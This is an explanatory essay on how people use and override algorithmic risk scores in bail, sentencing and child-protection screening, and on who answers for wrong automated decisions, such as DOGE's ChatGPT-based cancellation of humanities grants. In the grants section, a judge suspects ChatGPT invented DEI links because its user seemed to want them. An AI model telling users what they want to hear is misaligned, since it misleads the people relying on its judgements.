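The comparison was between an algorithm deciding alone and judges deciding alone. When a court adopts a risk score, a judge usually sees the score and can overrule it, so the practical question is whether her overrides improve the decisions.

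### Sixty-two judges and an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, answered this for an unnamed large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided from October 2016 to March 2020. The city used its own points system, similar to the PSA, and recommended detention for anyone with the highest score for new crime, about 16% of cases.

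The judges released 83% of defendants. They overruled the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases, jailing 12% of the people it recommended for release and releasing 54% of those it recommended for jail.

Some judges accept the algorithm's ranking of defendants and overrule it only because they want to release more or fewer people. To set these overrides aside and test only disagreements about the ranking, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

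effect of overriding = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Misconduct means missing court or being arrested for a new crime, and the rate counts only released defendants. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of those 80 commit misconduct, the rate is 17.5%. If the algorithm released the 80 with the lowest scores and 12 of them committed misconduct, its rate would be 15%, and the judge's overrides would have added 2.5 percentage points. A judge who followed the ranking exactly but released 80 people instead of 84 would add zero percentage points.

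The algorithm's rate again depends on people whom the judge jailed. Judges in this city rotate through shifts around the clock, so the assignment of defendants to judges is close to random, and judges on the same shifts see comparable defendants. The researchers took all defendants at or below a given risk score and plotted, for each judge, the share released against the misconduct rate among those released. They fitted a line through these points and extended it to a 100% release rate to estimate the misconduct rate if a judge released everyone at or below that score, as the algorithm would. They repeated this for a series of cut-off scores to cover the judges' different release rates.

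On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than if they had picked people to release at random, but this estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% estimates in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

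Luck explains only part of these differences between judges. A judge who looked one point worse than the algorithm in the earlier half of their cases was on average 0.69 points worse in the later half.

The judges might have been pursuing something other than low misconduct, for example by worrying about violence and ignoring missed court dates. Or the extended line might be misleading. The researchers reran the analysis to check:

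| Version of the analysis | Judges doing worse than the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Main result | 90% |
| Weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society | 91% |
| Extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge, then assuming the best and worst cases | At least 87% |
| Separately by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge | At least 74% in every group |
| Against a machine learning model instead of the city's points system | 95% |

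The results were similar when only missed court dates counted as misconduct, which partly answers the worry that re-arrest mostly measures policing. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, about a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so concern for fairness does not explain why the others did badly.

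### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores, and for defendants who looked similar in the data the algorithm used. Counting overrides would therefore not have identified them, just as it could not separate well-informed hiring managers from biased ones. Experience, political party and a law degree made no clear difference. Only a career in law enforcement did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

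The difference seems to lie in private information, meaning facts that the judges saw in a report before each hearing but that the score left out. These included the defendant's address and telephone number, details of the charge, and any warnings from a pretrial officer. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone or lived out of state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult and people with an officer's warning, although both facts predicted misconduct.

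The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case before them. After a different defendant on pretrial release was arrested for murder or another serious violent crime, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the weaker ones gave more importance to race when setting money bail, while the better ones gave more importance to mental health, drug problems and what the defendant could afford.

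The better judges also chose different conditions. For defendants with the same risk score, they were 10 percentage points less likely to set money bail, 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment or similar conditions, and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If treatment and supervision reduce misconduct, part of the better judges' advantage may come from these conditions rather than from choosing the right defendants to release.

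The split between better and weaker judges is also uncertain, because individual judges' results were too imprecise to classify with confidence. The researchers put a judge in the better group unless there was at least a 90% probability that she did worse than the algorithm, so some judges in that group probably did do worse. As a group, though, the better judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it.

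### The same scores with a new recommendation in Kentucky

A 2011 change in Kentucky provides evidence about how judges respond to a recommendation when the score behind it stays the same. The state used a checklist worth up to 24 points, and pretrial officers told judges over the phone whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. From June that year, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, meaning a score of 13 or less. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

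On the points scale that McKay reproduces, a single point could decide whether the state recommended release without money bail. A man with a pending case (7 points), a missed court date (2), an earlier misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scored 13 and got the recommendation. If officers could not verify that he had enough to live on, he got one more point and no recommendation.

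Albright used this cut-off to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk label. Before the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it, partly because judges heard the label "moderate" rather than "high". After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. Just above the cut-off, 16% of defendants avoided money bail, so the 6.2-point increase in the gap is about 40% of that rate.

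The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the change could have come from judges hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases, and on that basis put the effect of the recommendation alone at 30% to 40%. She also looked at people who scored zero on the risk assessment and faced only misdemeanour charges. Judges had little need for a risk level to see that these people were low risk, but the share who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

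Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges, since the legislature would share the blame if a defendant released on the state's advice committed a crime. Her results fit this explanation, although she could not observe the judges' motives. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found something similar with recommendations to detain. Judges facing re-election followed these much more often just before the vote and returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, with little change in defendants' misconduct.

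An earlier version of the Kentucky paper, by Albright (2024), broke the results down by race. The recommendation raised the share of white defendants avoiding money bail by 17.5 percentage points, but the share of Black defendants by only 9.4 points. Judges had treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races about equally before the law. A gap of about 10 points appeared afterwards, even though all of these defendants had the same recommendation. Most of the gap came from differences between judges, because those who saw more Black defendants responded less to the law. The 2025 version leaves this analysis out of its main text.

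A uniform recommendation can therefore widen a racial gap if judges decide for themselves when to follow it. Black defendants also became more likely to avoid money bail, so the wider gap does not show that the law made them worse off.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

The Kentucky judges changed their decisions a good deal, but the changes did not make the decisions more accurate. The most direct test of accuracy comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomised whether the judge saw a defendant's PSA report. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial and found that the report had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

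In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, first released in 2024, Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues then asked whether the risk score had made the bail decisions more accurate. They considered two kinds of mistake: requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it, and releasing without cash bail someone who then misbehaved. The first kind can't be seen in any single case, but random assignment makes it possible to compare the totals.

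Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. With the report, the judge releases 600 people who behave and 100 who don't. Without it, she releases 590 who behave and 90 who don't. Nobody knows how many of each 1,000 would have behaved if released, but the number should be about the same in both groups because the defendants were assigned at random. With the report, she therefore requires cash bail unnecessarily from ten fewer people, but she also releases ten more who misbehave, so the total number of mistakes is the same.

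In the real trial, the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The researchers also found that following the algorithm alone would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge.

The two studies measured different things, so this result need not contradict the one for the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the tool ranked defendants. The Dane County study tested the tool's actual recommendations, including the chosen cut-offs. A tool that ranks defendants well but recommends cash bail too often would do well in the first kind of test and badly in the second. The places, tools and judges also differed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Kentucky's law had an unusually large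 effect, at least on the use of money bail.

### Should courts automate release?

The finding that 90% of judges make the algorithm's choices worse seems to support taking the decision away from them. Angelova and colleagues say that automating release at the judges' existing rates would substantially reduce misconduct in the city they studied. They do not recommend it everywhere, and there are good reasons to be even more cautious.

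Their comparison deliberately leaves open how many people to release. That depends on how bad it is to jail someone needlessly compared with releasing someone who reoffends, as in the threshold calculation for two judges who agree on the risk. Kentucky's legislature made this choice when it set the cut-off score for recommending release. About 90% of defendants qualified, but judges had been releasing only about a third without money bail. To match that rate, the state would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4 instead of below 14, without changing how defendants were ranked.

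The choice of release rate may matter far more than the ranking. Angelova and colleagues estimate that using the algorithm's ranking at existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year, which they value at $2.8 million. Releasing everyone would require no algorithm and would free about 1,950 more people a year, which they value at about $58 million in earnings and government benefits.

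They add that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate from 15.9% of released defendants to an estimated 14.7%. The number of cases would still rise. At present, the judges release 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13.2 of those commit misconduct. If they released all 100, about 14.7 would. The rate would fall because there would be more released people to divide by. Keeping 17 more people out of jail may well justify the additional 1.5 or so cases of misconduct per 100 defendants.

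Most of the value in the $58 million comes from the harm that detention does. Judges and algorithms are both scored on misconduct before trial, and a jailed defendant can't commit any that counts. The score leaves out whether he lost his job or pleaded guilty to get home sooner. A system designed only to minimise pretrial misconduct would jail everybody, so somebody has to limit how many people it detains. The researchers reply that the law in this city requires judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, and that comparing judges and algorithms at the same release rate holds the amount of detention constant. This is a good defence of their measurement, but it doesn't help a legislature decide how much detention there should be.

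Judges can also lawfully consider relevant facts that the score omits. In one report from the city, the algorithm recommended release with regular visits to a pretrial officer. The officer disagreed, noting that the defendant was already on release for similar charges, showed signs of mental illness, and posed a threat to a victim, a witness or the community. It would be hard to defend a judge who ignored these concerns because the score was moderate. The average result shows that judges usually misuse such facts, but the facts still have value because the better judges use them well.

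Angelova and colleagues suggest adding to the algorithm the facts that the better judges rely on, teaching the other judges which facts matter, and telling judges what happened to the people they released. They also raise the possibility of restricting the least skilled judges, but a court would struggle to do that fairly. It would need years of cases to assess each judge, and even then the estimates would often be too noisy to tell whether she is one of the least skilled. Feedback is easier to justify because it doesn't harm a judge who turns out to be good.

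The judges in this study also worked under poor conditions. They generally decided from the report before the hearing, which took place by video, usually lasted less than five minutes and almost never involved a prosecutor. The results are strong evidence against quick review on paper, but weaker evidence about a judge who questions the defendant and hears from a lawyer who has had time to prepare.

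The results also do not carry over to sentencing, where a judge may lawfully consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. If a sentence seems wrong given the offender's risk, it may still be what the offender deserves.

### Eric Loomis and the secret formula

The leading American case on risk scores is about sentencing. In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing from an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the judge included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

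Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The company treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the score was accurate. He also objected that the score described how groups of similar offenders had behaved, not what he would do, and that it took his sex into account.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. It reasoned that he could check the answers behind the score, because they came from public records or from him, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The court allowed judges to consider the score, but not to use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or to make it the determining factor in a sentence.

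Checking the answers used to calculate a risk score is useful, but it does not show how much a wrong answer changes the score. After a parole board turned him down in 2016, Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found what he said was a mistake on his COMPAS form. Without knowing how COMPAS weighted the answers, he could not show what his score should have been. With the PSA, a defendant whose file wrongly lists a missed court date can look up how many points it added and work out the correct score in a minute.

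The Wisconsin court also required reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges that the company keeps the weights secret, that the scores rest on group data, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk. These warnings are sensible, but a judge still can't tell from them whether a particular score is too high or by how much. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a problem in deciding the case. The court had refused the company's request to file a brief explaining its product. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal.

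## Screening child-protection calls in Allegheny County

The bail judges mostly made worse choices when they overruled a risk score. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, also see a risk score and can overrule it. When a software fault made some scores wrong, the workers followed those scores less often than the correct ones.

### From a phone call to a score

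Teachers, police officers, doctors, relatives and neighbours call the county's hotline when they think somebody is mistreating a child. State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the law defines it. The county can choose whether to investigate the rest, which make up about 85% of reports and mostly allege neglect. Investigators visit the home and speak to people such as teachers, and in the worst cases a court removes the child. Closing a report without investigating can leave a child in danger, but an unnecessary investigation can be intrusive and frightening for a family.

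*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff decide which calls to investigate. A call worker writes down the caller's account, looks up the family in the county's records and recommends whether to investigate. The worker then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in use since August 2016, which calculates a score from 1 to 20 using hundreds of recorded facts about earlier reports to child services, criminal records, and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. A supervisor reads the report and the score and makes the final decision.

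For each child, the first version of the tool predicted the chance of another report within two years if the county did not investigate, and the chance of entering foster care within two years if it did. Staff saw only the highest of these scores among all the children in the report. Both outcomes are proxies for mistreatment, since a new report depends on someone calling and foster placement depends on officials and a court.

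If any child in a report had a foster-care score of 18 or more, the screen labelled an investigation "mandatory", although a supervisor could still close the report after documenting the reasons. The flag covered more than a quarter of the children in reports where staff could choose whether to investigate. Each point on the scale was meant to hold about 5% of children, so about 15% would be expected to score 18 to 20. The flagged share was probably higher partly because one high-scoring child flags every sibling in the report.

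The county has changed the tool several times. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a version that predicts only removal from the home. The tool now shows a high-risk notice instead of the number for the highest scores, and it recommends closing the report for low-scoring families without young children. The investigators who visit the home do not see the score.

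### When some of the scores were wrong

For more than a year after the launch, some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault as a natural experiment. For each report up to December 2017, they compared the score staff had seen with the score the tool should have shown. They excluded reports on which staff had no choice, leaving 27,575 child records, some from before the launch.

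Among families shown a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated nearly 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15% in the second. If staff had followed the score blindly, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not it was correct.

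Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases the tool flagged as mandatory and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. Below the top of the scale, overstated scores had little visible effect on how often staff investigated.

The comparison has a weakness, because a worker who ignored the score and read only the records would also have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low. But staff did not ignore the tool. Among children whose correct score called for a mandatory flag, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. A second weakness is that the "correct" score is only the tool's estimate of risk. The study shows that staff could compensate for a data fault, which is easier than knowing when a properly calculated forecast will turn out wrong.

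The workers could compensate because the fault affected only the tool's copy of the facts. A worker could open the county database, see four earlier reports, and wonder why the score was a 6. She had also heard the caller's account. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the tool didn't explain its scores. If it had listed "earlier reports: 0", a worker might have noticed the fault, or a busy one might have decided she didn't need to check.

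### The racial gap with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues compared staff's actual decisions between 2016 and 2018 with a hypothetical rule that let the tool decide alone, in which every child with a score of 15 or more would be investigated. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Under the staff's decisions, the gap was 9 points.

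The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors and sent a better set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the analysis. The first three rows below are their results, and the last follows from their count of flagged children:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
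|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory flags only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

In the corrected data, the rule based on a score of 15 would have selected about 59% of these children for investigation, and staff selected about 47%. Some of the difference between the gaps could therefore arise because the rule selects more children. The last row suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because a rule that selected only 27% would still have had a larger gap than staff did.

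The first two rows are nearly the same. On these figures, staff kept the tool from widening the racial gap, but the gap did not shrink much after they started using it.

### Why workers departed from the score

In July 2021 the researchers observed and interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors. Many of their reasons concerned facts that the score left out or weighed badly. One worker complained that the tool ignored what the caller had just said, even if the caller reported that a father had killed the mother in front of the children. Another described a family that investigators had recently visited and found to be coping. When an anonymous caller then made the same allegation, the tool again rated the family as high risk.

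The researchers also watched a worker handle a report with a score of 20, the maximum. The family had used public mental health services more than 50 times and had several earlier reports. The worker still wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and a home visit would achieve nothing. In another case, with a middling score of 11, a friend had reported a mother of four for using drugs and neglecting her children, and the report raised pressing concerns about some of the children's teeth. Somebody had also reported the family a month earlier because one child was missing school. The worker recommended an investigation because of the combination of concerns, and said she would have closed the report if there had been only one or two of them.

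Nine of the 13 workers thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public agencies, and too low if they had little. A parent's visits to a private therapist, for example, don't appear in the county's records. Some workers also discounted old entries. One, quoted in GroupLens's (2022) summary of the study, said that someone "in prison 10 years ago has nothing to do with what's going on today". Black families in the county tend to have more contact with public agencies, so discounting these records would narrow the racial gap even if nobody intended it.

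Five call workers thought about race directly because they believed that callers report Black families more readily. Others said they ignored race. The interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the data, so they provide plausible reasons for the smaller gap but can't establish how much each reason contributed.

### A smaller gap and a better decision

Tossing a coin for each report would have eliminated the racial gap but produced terrible decisions. A gap can also be partly justified if children in one group are in danger more often. To tell whether staff improved on the tool, we would need to know what was happening in each home, and the county seldom finds out about homes it doesn't visit.

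Cheng and colleagues tried to measure accuracy. They counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and closing a report as correct if neither happened. In the first data set, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the order reversed, with 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which was more accurate.

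The measure would have been flawed even with better data, because it depends on what happens after the decision. If an investigator finds children without enough food and arranges help, and the family recovers, nobody removes the children or reports them again, so the investigation counts as a mistake. If the tool recommends investigating a neglected child but staff close the report, the child is less likely to enter foster care because nobody visits, so the tool's recommendation may also count as a mistake.

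Rittenhouse and colleagues asked whether staff did better with the tool than without it. They compared 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, before and after the launch. After adjusting for the kind of report and the family's score, they found that the gap in investigation rates between reports involving Black and white children had fallen by about 3 percentage points, from 6.4. The gap fell most among the highest-scoring families, for whom the tool recommended an investigation by default. Before the launch, staff had been more likely to investigate a high-scoring family if it was Black, and the default reduced this difference.

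They also found fewer apparent errors. The share of reports that staff closed but that led to a removal within six months fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black families and from 1.5% to 1.2% for white families. Investigations that confirmed nothing also became rarer. A general trend does not explain this, because such investigations became more common over the same period among abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever the score. But abuse reports can't serve as a comparison for the decision to investigate, so other changes in the county could account for part of the narrower gap. The overall gap also widened again in later years, although the reduction among high scorers lasted. Two of the three authors helped develop the tool, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation.

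Together, the studies suggest that discretion helped in some cases and did harm in others. Staff corrected for families whom the tool scored too high because of old records, and the default limited how differently staff treated similar high-scoring families. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges' overrides widened a racial gap. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) take this difference as a sign that the effect of discretion depends heavily on the setting.

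### A randomised trial in Colorado

The best evidence that such a score can help children comes from a trial in a large Colorado county. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report it in *Better Together*, which shares its main title with the hiring study mentioned earlier. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly assigned the families of 4,681 children to have a score available or not. Families who were reported again kept their assignment.

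Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. Someone read the caller's allegation aloud, and then, for families in the score group, a team member looked up a score from 1 to 20. The score used the family's history, but not the new allegation, to predict whether a child would be removed from the home within two years. Teams could choose whether to consult it, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could have seen it.

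To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used hospital records from across the state, which do not depend on what child services decided to record. Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so this result is only suggestive on its own. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit also improved, and an improvement at least that large would arise by chance 4.6% of the time. The researchers registered the six measures in advance, but not the way they combined them. They found no clear effect on later reports or removals, though the trial was too small to detect moderate changes in removals.

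The teams in the score group made better choices about which families to investigate, although they did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring families more often. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the score group, compared with 6% in the other group. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, hospital records showed somewhat less later harm in the score group. A measure of how often staff followed the tool would have missed these improvements.

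Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history, so the teams could concentrate on what had changed. In the score group, the meeting notes more often contained references to siblings and custody, and words such as "new" and "prior". The benefit came mostly in difficult cases, including those where the notes contained signs of uncertainty. These findings fit the explanation but do not prove it, and simply seeing any number may have reminded people to consider the past.

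It also makes sense that the highest scorers did not receive more visits. Child services had already investigated 30% of these children within the previous year, so another visit might have added little. The teams could consider whether a visit would help, while the score only predicted how badly things might go.

The trial could not legally include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills used the trial's data to estimate the results of such a policy. They concluded that staff with the score would probably have done better than a rule requiring investigation of high-scoring cases. That conclusion depends on their modelling, whereas the reduction in hospital visits was measured by comparing randomly assigned groups.

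### Critics, the county and Oregon

About 13.5% of Allegheny County's population is Black, but more than half of the reports involve a Black child. The tool does not use race as an input, but it uses records from agencies such as the courts and the jail, in which Black families appear more often. Critics similarly argue that because the data include public mental health treatment, a parent who seeks help could raise the family's score. The Colorado tool excluded both race and disability. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the Allegheny tool discriminated against families with disabilities.

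The county has answered the related complaint that the tool penalises poverty. Its published replies, which Cheng and colleagues quote, state that for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families had without them. A supervisor pointed out that poor families may still score higher because of other records that tend to accompany benefits, such as those of public mental health treatment. The county stopped using benefits as an input in November 2018.

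The main defence of the screening tool is that people make every decision, so the 18-point gap describes a policy nobody has adopted. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison purely theoretical. They are right, but it is still useful because critics such as the political scientist Virginia Eubanks worry that a future government might automate the decisions to save money. The county has also been unusually open. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that it commissioned an ethical analysis before the launch and an independent evaluation afterwards. The county also let outsiders study a fault in its software.

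Wang and colleagues report that in 2022 Oregon withdrew a tool similar to Allegheny's after public criticism of racial bias in the Allegheny tool. The withdrawal is weak evidence about how well Oregon's tool worked, since the criticism concerned a different one. Los Angeles County and Illinois had earlier dropped commercial products after brief trials because of high error rates and secret methods, though Los Angeles later began working with the Allegheny tool's designers. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union found that 26 states had considered predictive tools for child welfare.

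Allegheny County has kept its tool. In a paper revised in May 2026, Rittenhouse and colleagues describe it as part of the county's current process and say the latest version is the third, in use since 2019.

### What the call workers had

Unlike the Dutch officials who checked childcare claims, an Allegheny call worker had the caller's account, which the score left out, and could phone for more information or send a colleague to check. She also had the original records and time to read them, whereas Cigna's doctors spent about a second on each claim. She formed her own view before running the tool, so the score was less likely to shape what she looked for.

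Unlike Australia's aged care assessors, supervisors had the authority to change the outcome, and they often closed even "mandatory" reports. Staff worked in one room, overheard each other's calls and discussed doubtful cases, which gave them another chance to catch mistakes.

It also helped that the call workers at the time of the fault had learned to read the county's records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired since the launch would notice a wrong score as readily, and suggest that they may need training to work from the raw records.

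## Who answers for a wrong automated decision

A supervisor in Allegheny County who closes a "mandatory" report has to document her reasons, so if the child later comes to harm, the county knows whom to ask. Responsibility was much less clear in most of the other systems. Often one organisation chose the rule, another built the software, and the person named on the letter had made no decision. An accountability gap exists when a decision was wrong and nobody can be made to explain it, correct it or compensate for it.

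### How ChatGPT sorted humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, writers and museums. The grants were worth over $100 million. Some people who lost fellowships say they had already taken leave from their jobs, as the grants required.

In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026), the judge in the lawsuits over the cancelled grants, described how the government chose which grants to cancel. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff had rated each grant for its connection to DEI and related subjects. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team in the president's office, then looked for more grants to cancel among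 those the staff had marked "not applicable". One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it.

This was a judgement task with a very loose criterion. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of the plastics industry's influence on building codes, an exhibition about whaling, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT was supplying reasons because Fox seemed to want them, which is plausible but untested. The wording of the question alone may explain the answers, because almost any humanities project relates "at all" to somebody's culture.

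NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, asked DOGE to spare the grants whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, but he told Fox that "it's your decision". Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh refused. DOGE sent the termination letters with McDonald's signature typed at the bottom. He testified that he had not known ChatGPT had been used.

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and that nobody could name a grant Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. On 7 May 2026 she ruled that the cancellations violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She ordered the government to withdraw the letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's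 *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. A federal appeal court is now considering the case, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

McMahon thought many of ChatGPT's labels were absurd, but her free speech ruling did not depend on their accuracy. Cancelling grants for their viewpoint would have been just as unlawful if ChatGPT had identified the DEI projects perfectly.

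### The cases side by side

| Case | Who made the rule | Who built the system | Who signed | Who could explain it | Who paid or took the blame | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angela Lipps's arrest | Fargo police, without a written policy | Clearview AI | A judge, at a detective's request | The detective | Nobody yet; she is suing | Over 5 months to dismissal |
| Robodebt | Australian government | Its welfare agency | Usually nobody | The agency | Taxpayers | 4 years to stop, 11 to the second settlement |
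| Uber suspensions | Uber | Uber | Nobody, according to the regulator | Uber | Uber, if its appeal fails | 6 years from complaint to fine |
| Australian home care | Health department | Health department and its advisers | An official who had to accept the result | The department, but not the assessor | Officials blamed assessors' entries | Unresolved after a year |
| nH Predict | UnitedHealth | Its subsidiary naviHealth | Medical staff, according to UnitedHealth | Not established | Nobody yet | Lawsuit open since 2023 |
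| Workday | Each employer | Workday | The employer, according to Workday | Not established | Nobody yet | Lawsuit open since 2023 |
| Eric Loomis's sentence | The court | The maker of COMPAS | The judge | Only the company | Nobody; he lost | None |
| Allegheny's faulty scores | The county | Outside researchers | A supervisor | The county, but the tool gave no reasons | Nobody | Over a year |
| Humanities grants | DOGE, citing the president's orders | OpenAI | The acting chairman, in name only | DOGE's employees | The government, subject to appeal | 13 months to a ruling |

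In every row of the table, a person or organisation chose the rule. Uber held all the roles, so the Dutch regulator had little doubt about whom to fine. Where different people held them, each could blame another. The table probably makes correction look faster than it usually is, because most of these cases came to light through a lawsuit or an official investigation, and many wrong decisions presumably never reach either.

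Four gaps recur:

- The person affected gets no reason they can contest, as with Robodebt's debt notices, which left out the calculation.
- The vendor says the customer decides while the customer points to the system, as when SCHUFA said that lenders made the decisions and the lender could not explain the score.
- The nearest employee takes the blame for a result she could not change, as Australia's aged care assessors did.
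- An agency makes policy inside its software without the procedure the law requires for rules, which is a criticism of eCAT, the software that US officials use to assess disability claims.

### Technological due process

Under American law, an agency generally owes people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away their benefits. Before it adopts a binding rule, it usually has to publish a proposal and invite comments. In her 2008 article *Technological Due Process*, the law professor Danielle Citron argued that software combines the two activities, because the same code decides one person's case and sets policy for everybody else. Agencies using such software often provided neither protection.

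Her main example was Colorado's benefits system, where programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules. The rules came from mistakes and shortcuts in translating the law into code, and nobody had voted on them or published them. They led to hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that an agency can explain its decisions to people. She also proposed that officials who hear appeals explain in detail how much they relied on the software, and that they learn about automation bias. She recommended that agencies test their systems, open the code to outsiders, and avoid automating decisions that call for discretion.

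She also answered the objection that such hearings cost too much. Courts deciding how much procedure a person is due weigh the person's interest and the chance of preventing an error against the cost to the government. Suppose an expert charges $50,000 to examine a benefits program after a claimant loses $3,000. If the same faulty line of code has cost 1,000 people $3,000 each, finding it is worth $3 million, provided the agency then corrects all 1,000 cases. Australia's welfare agency avoided doing so by treating each tribunal defeat as an exception.

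An audit trail is easiest to produce when programmers wrote the rules. Fox's spreadsheet recorded ChatGPT's explanation for every grant, but a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Citron's other demands would still have helped, particularly the requirement to define DEI publicly before applying the definition.

### Vendors and the nearest employee

Montgomery contrasts Workday's defence with that of Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after booking. In 2024 the airline argued before a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal disagreed. Workday argues the reverse, that humans make the decision, not its software. Montgomery considers these the same tactic because each places the decision wherever it does the institution the least harm.

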